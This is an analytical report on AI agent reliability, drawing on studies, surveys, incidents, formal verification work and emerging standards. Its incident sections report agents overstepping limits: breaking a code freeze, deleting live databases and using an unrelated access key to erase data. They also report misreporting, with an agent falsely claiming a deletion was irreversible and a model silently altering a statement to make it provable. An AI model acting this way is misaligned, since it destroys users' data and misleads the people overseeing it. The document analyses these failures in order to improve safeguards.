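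Few other office jobs have tests that reveal mistakes within minutes, or an easy way to undo them. A letter to a supplier, for example, has no such test and can't be unsent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions that customers' agents took with tools. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the actions, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that companies have mostly used agents where mistakes can be undone.

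How much of the resulting dependability comes from the model? A made-up example shows how the parts combine:

| Stage | Assumption | Faulty changes left |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a change | 10% contain a fault | 10% |
| Automatic tests | Catch 70% of faults | 3% |
| Human review | Catches 40% of the rest | 1.8% |
| Release to a few users first | Exposes 80% of the rest | 0.36% |

The 40% is close to what Dissanayake and colleagues measured for programmers looking for hidden defects. In this example, the older practices cut faults by a factor of 28, which adds nearly one and a half nines of reliability. A model that made half as many mistakes would halve the final figure to 0.18%. Actual checks overlap more than the example assumes, because reviewers often miss the same faults that tests miss.

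The example also shows how a company can ship more faults with a better model. If the model's error rate halves but the company merges four times as many changes, twice as many faults reach its users. If reviewers then stop reading the changes, the share of merged changes that are faulty rises too.

Nobody has directly measured how much of the improvement in coding agents comes from the model and how much from the tool around it. Anthropic's internal data give some idea of the model's contribution. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The tool was also improving over those months, so the gains can't all be attributed to the model.

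The best evidence for the older practices is that the same models help some teams and not others. Google Cloud (2025) reports that teams gained from AI when they had quick feedback and could change one part of a program without disturbing the rest. Teams with slow processes and tightly connected programs gained little or nothing. Spotify responded to a more than twofold rise in monthly merged changes by strengthening its testing, monitoring and ability to reverse releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

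### How long agents run unattended

Most coding agents work alone only briefly. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened slightly.

That growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that users were learning to trust the tool and trying more ambitious work, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It notes that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours.

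But that horizon is for 50% reliability. Under the half-life model, an agent with a five-hour horizon completes 99% of tasks only if they would take a person about four minutes or less. Agents usually work faster than people, so a 45-second turn could easily cover a few minutes of human work. Users who want 99% reliability may therefore have good reason to keep turns about that short.

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they apparently stop approving each step and start watching for trouble instead. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced group also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic can't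 tell whether it stopped at the right moments.

Agents had less supervision on complex tasks. Some human involvement accompanied 87% of the actions customers' agents took on simple tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Using data from after the release of Claude Opus 4.7, Jellyfish Research found in *AI Agent Autonomy* that the top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour. More than 80% of long turns had little supervision.

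### Whether programmers got faster

In early 2025, an experiment by METR found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. METR recruited 16 people who knew their open-source projects well and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers who had taken part in the first study took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newcomers took 4% less time, and their interval also included no effect. METR considers these results unreliable because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true gain was probably larger. In METR's later experiment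 with a fixed research task, switching to a newer model was enough to nearly halve the time needed.

Surveys are a poor substitute, because METR's first participants badly misjudged their own speed. Their results also conflict: DX reports that developers save more time with AI every quarter, while InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes an Atlassian survey in which the share reporting savings of ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. Some of that drop could be due to people forgetting how long the work used to take, and some to time spent correcting AI's output, which engineering leaders mentioned more than developers did.

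Delivery has not sped up as much as coding, as Demirer, Yang and Musolff also found. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports data from the software-testing company CircleCI on 22 million automated builds from August 2026. Daily activity on unfinished work had grown 40% since the first quarter, but activity on the main versions of software had grown only 17%, and most teams were not shipping any faster. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a JetBrains report that also found teams under pressure from reviews.

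### Failure rates and the quality of the code

DORA measures failures in two main ways (RedMonk, 2025). The change failure rate is the share of deployments, or releases of changes into live use, that fail. The rework rate is the share of deployments that are unplanned and made to fix problems in live use. In 2025, DORA found that teams using more AI delivered more, but "often at the cost of stability" (Harvey, 2025, in *DORA 2025*).

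The reports do not show how large the instability is in practice. DORA gives effects in standard deviations, and its head, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the gains in delivery were "not a huge improvement". A survey also can't show that AI caused the instability, since companies in a hurry may both adopt AI and release carelessly. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA's May 2026 report describes productivity dipping for one to three months after adoption before it rises, so a survey of recent adopters would make agents look worse than they are.

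Records from companies' own systems are more alarming. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes 2026 data on 22,000 developers. Bugs per developer had risen by 54% and production incidents per merged change by 243%. The median time a change spent in review rose more than fivefold, while 31% more changes were merged without review. Faros sells tools for managing these problems, and its customers may not be typical, but increases this large are hard to attribute to selection alone.

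CircleCI's data look better. In August 2026 the share of main-version builds that passed their tests had recovered from a five-year low, and teams were repairing broken builds sooner. This is compatible with Faros's data, because failed builds are mistakes that tests caught before release and incidents are mistakes that they missed. Teams seem to have become better at handling the mistakes their tests can detect.

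Studies of how easy AI-written code is to maintain have mixed results. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg and colleagues (2025) had 151 people, nearly all professionals, add a feature to a program with or without AI. Other programmers then extended the resulting code without AI and found the two kinds about equally easy to work with. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He and colleagues (2025) compared 807 open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters sped up for a month or two, but their code stayed about 41% more complex and triggered about 30% more warnings from automatic checks. The first study tested a single feature, while the second followed whole projects over months, which is closer to how maintenance problems build up. Both used tools from before the improvement of December 2025.

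### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent part of July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent and posted about it daily on X. The agent had direct access to the app's live database because Replit did not then separate test data from live data by default. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but nothing in the software enforced the freeze.

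On about the ninth day the failure unfolded like this:

1. The agent ran a query on the database and got an empty result.
2. It treated this as a fault to repair and, despite the freeze, ran a command that changes a database's structure.
3. The command wiped the live records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.
4. When Lemkin asked, the agent admitted the deletion but told him that it could not be reversed.
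5. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it restored the data.

The agent also produced the explanation that it had "panicked", which is weak evidence about the cause because a language model can write a plausible account of any error after the fact. The agent's permissions are a better explanation. Without write access to the live database, it would have done no harm at step 2, however badly it misread the query. Lemkin could have lost the data permanently if he had believed the false statement at step 4.

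Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, worked on a one-click way to restore projects from backup, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. None of these changes required a better model. Separating test and live databases was standard practice in professional software long before agents, but Replit lets anyone build an app, and its customers had no reason to know that.

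### Two deletions in 2026

Better models did not end this kind of accident. In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. He managed both sites with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud services based on a file listing what exists. Claude had advised keeping the two sites separate, but Grigorev combined them to save a little money. The file was missing from his new computer, so Terraform created duplicates of existing services, and he asked the agent to remove the duplicates. After he supplied the old file, the agent used Terraform to delete everything listed in it, including the live course database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups.

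Amazon found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored the data about a day later. Grigorev wrote that he had relied too much on the agent. He turned on deletion protection, moved his backups outside Terraform's control and now runs destructive commands himself.

Two months later, Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, reported a faster accident. A Cursor agent using Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when its login details failed. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held both live data and Railway's backups of it, and deleting everything took nine seconds. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but Railway's keys weren't restricted to particular tasks. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions no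 longer take effect immediately.

PocketOS had separate test and live systems, the main protection that Replit had added nine months earlier, but the key worked on both. Replit's fix protected only its own customers. Boiler safety also spread this way, one owner or insurer at a time, until a general rule arrived. In all three cases somebody recovered the data, twice with a supplier's help, which the customer could not have counted on.

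### Proofs instead of tests

A formal proof can show that a program works on every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. Engineers have therefore wanted proofs for critical software since the 1960s, but the labour involved has made them very rare. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Formal verification was one of the technologies in Redwine and Riddle's study that had not reached general use by 1985, and it still had not by 2025.

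Language models suit this work unusually well because a small program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. The model itself doesn't need to be reliable, since an accepted proof is as good as any other even if the model succeeds on only one attempt in a hundred.

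Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project on 123 open-source libraries, pieces of code that many programs share. Google already tested these libraries by fuzzing, or feeding them huge numbers of random inputs to see whether they crash. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned each fuzz test into a mathematical statement that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them.

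EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's no-crash proofs covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs ran to about 180 million lines, and while writing them Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory, the kind of flaw that attackers exploit.

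The comparison with seL4 makes the new project look stronger than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. Most of the new proofs show only that a program won't crash, so a library that unpacked a file incorrectly without crashing would still pass. They also apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running one task at a time. Most servers and many laptops use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the two security firms believe is the first such proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux. Even with these limits, completing proofs for 123 libraries in a few weeks is a very large reduction in effort.

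### What a proof leaves open

A proof can be correct and still describe the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus, whose firm sells verification, describe two ways this happens in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). One is that the mathematical model may not match the program. When researchers asked Claude to model one database's method for keeping copies in agreement, it returned roughly the textbook version, which passed every check but had little to do with the actual code. In the researchers' benchmark, leading AI systems wrote nearly perfect notation, but their mathematical models matched the real software only about 46% of the time. The libraries project avoided this problem by working directly on the compiled programs.

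The other risk is that the formal statement is not what anyone meant. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, researchers asked an AI system to formalise a deliberately false statement: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system added the assumption that x is a whole number, without saying so. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Rewarding an AI agent for completing proofs gives it an incentive to make this kind of change.

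Proved software can also fail in the parts that nobody proved. Ten agents built lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved it correct without human help, as kirancodes.me describes. A test then ran it 105 million times. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that the test found no memory errors in the program's own code, but did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one of them in the supporting software that the program needs to run.

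Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks AI has already made formal verification mainstream, and warns that people mean very different things when they call a system verified. Proofs that are easy to produce should help most with code that has a precise purpose and many users, such as compression, encryption and file formats. They will help less with a company's own refund system until somebody defines its rules just as precisely. A proof about a program also doesn't limit what the agent that wrote it can do. The commands that erased Lemkin's and Grigorev's databases did what their designers intended, so proving them correct wouldn't have saved either database.

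## Agents in other business work

Outside software development, many companies have tried agents and some use them every day, but mostly for narrow jobs whose results a person checks. In the most detailed study of agents in live use, about two-thirds of the agents took no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Office work rarely has the quick automatic tests that coding agents rely on, and agents often can't easily use the records and older systems they need.

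### How teams run agents in live use

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose agents already served real users, 14 of them in full production and six in pilots. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 whose systems had reached production or a pilot. The agents worked in 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services. Respondents could skip questions, so some results rest on few answers:

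| Finding | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| The agent takes fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 |
| People check the output | 74% | 31 |
| Another AI model checks the output | 52% | 31 |
| Fixed rules check the output | 42% | 31 |
| The agent follows a workflow that the team laid out in advance | 80% | 20 interviews |
| The team has no standard set of test cases | 75% | 20 interviews |

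The 74% is based on only 31 responses, so its margin of error is about 15 points. Many teams combine checking methods. In two of the interviewed teams, an AI model scores its confidence in each answer. Experts see the low-scoring answers, and the team also samples the high-scoring ones.

One team's agent prepares requests asking health insurers to approve treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each step but can't change the order or the goal. Only one of the 20 teams lets its agent explore freely, and that agent works in an isolated test environment.

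Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top development priority for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. In interviews, teams repeatedly said that their tests covered too few cases, that agents made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, and that older systems and security rules restricted what an agent could do. Upgrading to a new model could also break a workflow built around the old model's behavior, so one team kept old models running alongside new ones.

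The study covers teams that got an agent to users, and the researchers found many of them through their own professional networks, so it is weak evidence of how many companies succeed. But inexperience does not explain the narrow limits, because some of these teams worked at large technology companies with their own AI laboratories. The data are from April to November 2025, so agents may run longer now.

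### Data, security rules and old tools

*Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing* (Edwards, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) draws on 33 interviews at 28 companies and public bodies, including NASA and the energy manufacturer GE Vernova. It reports that three things limited adoption more than the models' ability did: data was scattered and in forms that software could not easily read, security and regulatory requirements were strict, and many older design programs had no interface through which an agent could operate them.

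This result differs from that of Pan and colleagues, whose respondents put technical performance first, because the two studies asked different people. Pan and colleagues' teams had already given their agents access to the data they needed, so the remaining problem was whether the agents got things right. Many of the engineering firms had not yet provided that access. Edwards and colleagues also found that firms would not adopt agents they could not verify and audit, so reliability still mattered to them.

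At least eight of the 28 organisations do defence work, so security rules probably featured more than they would in an average firm. But companies in other fields have the same trouble with data. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years combining its customer records and replacing separate systems before it launched an agent to help fans (Lorica, 2026, *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*).

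A better model does not remove the need for data preparation, although AI can speed it up. The data company Lovelace told Lorica that some of its projects of this kind now take days instead of months. If that becomes common, this obstacle could shrink much faster than it did for earlier business software.

### Did companies lose trust in agents in 2026?

Monthly surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat suggest a sudden loss of trust in AI agents. They asked whether a company would let an agent put a code or system change into live use on automated test results alone, with nobody validating it. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share of companies allowing or planning this fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. These figures include companies that already allow it for some low-risk agents or changes and those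 building towards it within a year.

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) gives the June results, and Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026) gives the number of respondents in July:

| Survey | Respondents | Percentages based on | Already allow | Building towards it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | Apparently all respondents | 34% | 33% | 66% |
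| July | 108 | Those whose companies use autonomous agents | Not given | Not given | 75% |
| August | 140 | Those whose companies use autonomous agents | 32% | 24% | 56% |
| August | 140 | All respondents | 27% | 20% | 47% |

The drop is too large to be ordinary sampling error. If the surveys were random samples and July had the same share of agent users as August, the 95% interval for the drop would be about 6 to 32 points. A change in the respondents' job roles doesn't explain it either. August's survey had more people with the final say on AI purchases, but they were the more permissive group in both months, so having more of them should have raised the total.

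However, VentureBeat's surveys were not random samples, because a different group of readers and panel members chose to take part each month. Renascence reports that the share who trusted automated tests rose from 5% in June to 13% in July, yet willingness to rely on those tests fell just afterward. Few companies would drop a year-long engineering plan within a month, so much of the August fall probably came from a change in who answered.

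The share of companies that already allow unreviewed changes moved much less. It was 34% in June and either 27% or 32% in August, depending on who is counted, and either difference could be due to chance. Companies' plans may have changed, but the surveys show no clear change in what they do. The surveys also covered code and system changes, so they are a poor guide to whether a company would let an agent pay an invoice.

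How often tests miss faults is more useful for judging reliability. Of the August respondents whose companies test agents before release, 61% said that at least one agent or language-model feature had passed testing in the past year and then failed in front of customers. In June, VentureBeat found that 51% of companies monitored only whether a live agent was running properly, using measures such as speed and error messages, while 23% automatically checked whether its answers were right. A company in the first group may not learn about a wrong refund until a customer complains.

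### Vendor surveys and official statistics

Surveys by companies that sell AI products or services report very different levels of trust in agents, largely because their questions are worded differently. RCPmag (2026) reports a survey by the cloud consultancy Caylent in which 98% of business leaders would let agents make changes to live systems under specific conditions. Lichtenberg (2025), in Fortune, covers a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders, sponsored by Amazon's cloud division and the automation software company Workato, in which only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own. A leader who would allow only trivial changes, after several checks, would count towards the 98% but not the 6%.

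Vendor surveys also report high use of agents. Jitterbit (2026), another automation company, surveyed more than 1,500 IT decision-makers in the US, Britain and Brazil for *The State of Agentic AI & Automation*. Respondents had an average of 28 agents deployed and expected 40 by the end of the year. A few companies with hundreds of agents can raise an average like this. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers described in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), over half said their AI could act on its own.

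The US Census Bureau's figures are much lower. Every two weeks it asks roughly 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share that had rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. These figures cover every kind of AI, so the share using agents must be smaller still.

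Business size explains part of the difference, since most American businesses are small and vendors mostly survey large ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculated recent averages of 40.7% for businesses with at least 250 employees and 21% to 24% for those with fewer than 50. The Census Bureau's *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that the overall rate for the winter of 2025–26 rises from 18% to 32% when businesses are weighted by employee count.

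Wording also affects the results of official surveys. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 10% of businesses said yes. The broader question that replaced it raised the figure to about 18%. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau changed the term "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence", which could affect later results.

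Most businesses that use AI use it lightly. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), who analysed about 117,000 responses for the Bureau, found that 57% of these businesses used it in only one to three business functions. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones. The response rate was about 10%, so the businesses that answered may differ from the rest, but the sample is far larger and broader than any vendor's.

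Few companies have seen AI affect staffing. In the same Census survey, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found a much higher rate of AI use, 69%, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. If unattended agents were already doing much of these companies' work, more executives should have noticed an effect.

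These results are nearly a year old, and use has grown since. At the pace of the past year, 40% of American businesses would be using some kind of AI in the second half of 2028. Redwine and Riddle used 40% as their first milestone for popularization. Agents would reach 40% later, unless most businesses that adopt AI start with agents.

Businesses have recently been good at predicting their own AI use a few months ahead. TechInformed describes a government comparison in which just over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. This longer forecast is harder to trust because nobody has yet been able to check forecasts that far ahead.

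### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and weak risk controls. ITPro's *Is enterprise agentic AI adoption matching the hype?* reports that 31% of respondents in a Gartner poll planned to wait for the technology to develop before investing further.

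More than half of the forecast period has passed, but no public register counts agent projects or cancellations. The available surveys measure related things:

- Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. This counts firms, not projects. If every firm ran ten projects and each project had a 7% chance of being dropped, about 52% of firms would drop at least one.
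- Sellers (2026), in *AI Agent Statistics*, reports that 71% of respondents said fewer than half of their department's agents reach long-term production. If departments had equal numbers of agents, at least 36% of all agents would fall short. Some of those could still be in trials.
- The energy research company Wood Mackenzie told Lorica's sources that 88% of its AI trials never reached widespread use. That is one company, and its figure includes AI projects of every kind.

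Companies have also run into the problems Gartner cited as reasons for its forecast. In McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget* (2026), 93% of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets. The forecast therefore looks plausible, but it may never be possible to check, because a company that replaces one agent with a better one could count the first as either cancelled or upgraded.

A 40% cancellation rate would be high but not extraordinary, since Gibbs's 1994 figures imply that companies cancelled one in four large software systems. Cancellations are also weak evidence about reliability, because a company can drop a working agent that costs too much, or keep an unreliable one because somebody checks its output.

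There is little evidence on how quickly the surviving projects reach full use. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (Breunig, 2025) cites an earlier McKinsey survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents had agents beyond the pilot stage, not counting off-the-shelf tools. McKinsey's 2026 survey found that 62% of organisations had moved past experiments, but that figure covers AI in general, so comparing the two would greatly exaggerate the progress of agents.

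### Grid studies, credit memos and two retreats

Duke Energy, an American electricity company, uses agents to help plan its grid. The agents coordinate the engineering simulations that planners need, and engineers review the results and make the decisions. This work suits agents well because established simulation software does the calculations and, as long as the engineers notice a poor result, it only wastes some of their time rather than causing a power cut.

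At the Singaporean bank DBS, chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos, the documents that analyse whether a borrower is likely to repay. People remain responsible for the final analysis. One likely reason is that errors can accumulate over such a long chain. If each of 75 agents were right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoiled the memo, only 47% of memos would be sound. If each were right 99.9% of the time, 93% would be sound. In practice some mistakes matter little and later agents may correct others, but a bank would still be unwise to lend on an unchecked memo.

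Lorica, who describes both cases, warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. The cases are therefore good evidence that large companies use agents in serious work, but they don't reliably show how often the agents are right.

Meta tried something much more ambitious, an internal effort to become "AI-native", and abandoned it, according to an Ars Technica article summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The plans included cutting some teams by 60%, and the article describes agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions". If a team cut by that much produced as much as before, each remaining person would be responsible for two and a half times as much work. Duke Energy and DBS kept the people who check the agents' work, but Meta's plan would have removed many of them while the amount to check was growing.

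*The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how Ford also reversed course after handing checks on vehicle quality to automated systems and letting go of veteran engineers who had done them. In June 2026 it put 350 experienced engineers, some of them former employees, back on quality work. A Ford vice president said the company had mistakenly thought that AI and a set of design requirements would be enough to produce a good product. The engineers presumably knew things that nobody had written into the requirements. Ford's systems may not have been agents in the sense used here, but companies could make the same mistake with agents.

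Illingworth also describes a more successful agent at IBM, which answers 94% of employees' questions to the personnel department. People handle the remaining 6%, which are probably the hardest questions. Some of the agent's answers may be wrong, so its reliability could be lower than 94%.

### Tests on paid work

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests whether agents can replace freelancers on complete jobs. It contains 240 projects from 23 kinds of digital freelance work, such as design and video, all based on work with a known market price. Evaluators judge whether a client would accept the agent's result in place of the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agents succeeded on fewer than 3% of the projects.

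That result is more than a year old. The best 50% time horizon METR measured grew more than fourfold between August 2025 and May 2026, so today's agents would very probably do better. But none of the agents Epoch AI tested in November 2026 met its standard for employees.

Agents can do badly on these tests and still be useful at a bank. A freelancer has to understand a vague request, produce the whole result and notice any mistakes, whereas DBS splits its work into small parts and gives the last part to a person. An agent that can do 80% of each project scores zero on the *Remote Labor Index* but could save a company a lot of time if the other 20% is quick to find and fix.

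### Why narrow permissions and human review recur

The teams in these studies work in very different businesses, but most restrict what an agent can do and have a person check the result. Pan and colleagues found that some agents can read a live system but not change it, others work in a copy of the system until their changes pass fixed checks, and others have only the access rights of the person using them.

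Slow feedback is one reason. The team whose agent prepares insurance requests finds out about a mistake only when a claim costs money or a patient's approval is late. Until then, a person's judgement is the only check. A company can't build a good automatic check from past mistakes if it learns about them months later.

Stopping often also keeps errors from building up. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right and a job has 100 steps. A reviewer looks at the work after every ten steps and repairs whatever mistakes they find:

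| Review | Jobs finished without a mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Every ten steps, catching 40% of faulty blocks | 55% |
| Every ten steps, catching 90% of faulty blocks | 91% |

The 40% is close to what the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment achieved. Even a mediocre reviewer helps, but the company has to pay for ten reviews per job. A limit of ten steps is therefore reasonable with today's agents, and companies should be able to raise it as agents make fewer mistakes per step.

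Permissions limit the harm an agent's mistakes can do, no matter how often it makes them. For example, an agent without permission to send money can't send it to the wrong account. The limits still apply when a company changes models, so the company doesn't have to measure this protection again.

Someone also has to answer for the result. In the engineering firms that Edwards and colleagues studied, agents did not take on responsibility for engineering decisions, and firms fitted them into existing design reviews. A more reliable agent would make these reviews quicker, but firms would still need a named engineer. Pan and colleagues think human review may remain a deliberate part of agent systems for this kind of reason.

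Tight limits make an agent less useful. Staff at the ride-hailing company Lyft told Lorica that an agent with a fully scripted workflow can't handle situations its developers did not foresee. Lyft sends sensitive matters such as fraud and safety to people, but doesn't prescribe every step the agent takes on other cases. This probably keeps the agent more useful than a fixed script would.

Human approval can also produce the evidence a company needs to relax an agent's limits, if the company records each correction. If reviewers caught every mistake, 3,000 approvals in a row without a correction would show, by the rule of three, that the agent is at least 99.9% reliable on that kind of case. But reviewers miss some mistakes. If they catch only 40% of them, 3,000 clean approvals show an error rate below 0.25%, and the company would need about 7,500 to show 99.9% reliability. It could get there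 sooner by having a second person check a random sample of approved cases more carefully.

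## Standards, audits and insurance for agents

By late 2026, agents have early versions of most of the institutions that made boilers safer, including standards, outside inspection and insurance. But the standards are mostly drafts or voluntary guidance, and the new reporting and audit laws cover the companies that develop the largest models, not those that deploy agents. None of the main standards efforts has set a limit on how often an agent may fail. A company that buys an agent still has to decide for itself how reliable the agent must be and how to check.

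### Standards under way

The US standards agency, NIST, launched a programme on agents in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the programme's work as writing voluntary guidelines for industry to build on, removing barriers to shared protocols, and researching how agents can prove their identity. NIST collected comments on security and identity that spring. By late October its staff had published the second in a series of blog posts on identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In November NIST (2026) released a draft report defining terms for attacks on agents and the defences against them, which it intends as a common language for later standards. Comments on the draft close on 18 December.

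International standards are no further along. In June ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, listed a three-part specification on AI and functional safety as a committee draft. Functional safety concerns equipment that is safe only while its control systems work correctly. In April Singapore proposed a standard for testing generative AI, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The standard would cover benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. ISO has also registered a project on how organisations should combine people and AI systems, which could cover human review. ISO standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication, so the testing standard will probably appear around 2029.

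Shared protocols have moved much faster than formal standards, because a company can publish one without waiting for a committee. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, which agents use to call tools, in November 2024. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent, which handles messages between agents. These protocols mainly help systems work together, but they can carry some safety information. Since March 2025, Anthropic's protocol has let suppliers label their tools as read-only or destructive, and the software running an agent can use these labels to decide when to ask a person for approval. The labels are not guaranteed to be accurate, and the protocol's developers warn against relying on those from untrusted suppliers.

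Much of the remaining work is about establishing which agent is acting, for whom, and what it may do. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, names eight standards organisations working on parts of AI and finds less duplication between the two main internet bodies than one might expect. In July, the United Nations' digital agency launched a focus group on keeping agents identifiable and under human control (Constantin, 2026, *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar argues that open standards are needed to prove that a person authorised an agent's purchases. Shikiar runs the FIDO Alliance, which writes login standards and so has an interest in the work.

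Better permissions could have prevented the PocketOS deletion, in which an agent erased live data with a key its owner had created for managing web addresses. They would not stop an agent that is authorized to issue refunds from issuing the wrong one.

### What a failure limit would have to specify

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is the strictest of several. American regulators allow a hazardous failure, which could seriously injure a few people, once in ten million hours, and a major one, which adds a lot to the crew's workload, once in 100,000. A similar scheme for agents would need a unit to replace the flight hour, a definition of failure and a ranking of failures by the harm they do. Here is what one might look like for an agent that handles refunds, with invented limits:

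| Failure | Limit | Trials without a failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful reply | 1 in 100 cases | 300 |
| Wrong refund | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| One customer's data sent to another | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

A help desk with 3,000 cases a week could check the second limit in one week but would need 19 years to check the third. A standard would have to address that kind of failure through design instead, for instance by requiring that the agent can open only the record of the customer it is talking to.

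Aviation does something similar with software. The billion-hour target applies to an aircraft's systems, but regulators don't ask for a failure rate for the code inside them. Instead, they accept DO-178C, a standard that requires more checking the more harm a fault could do. For the most critical code, developers must trace every requirement through to the code and its tests. So a standard that only describes a process can still be strict. But nobody can trace a requirement to a particular part of a language model. Engineers could apply such a process to the scaffold, but they would still depend on testing for the model.

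ISO's drafts on functional safety are the most likely to lead to a numerical limit, because that field already uses such limits. Its general standard, IEC 61508, requires that a rarely used safety device at the strictest level fail dangerously less than once per 10,000 times it is needed. But functional safety standards are meant for machinery and industrial plant, so they would cover few office agents.

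### Reporting and audit duties

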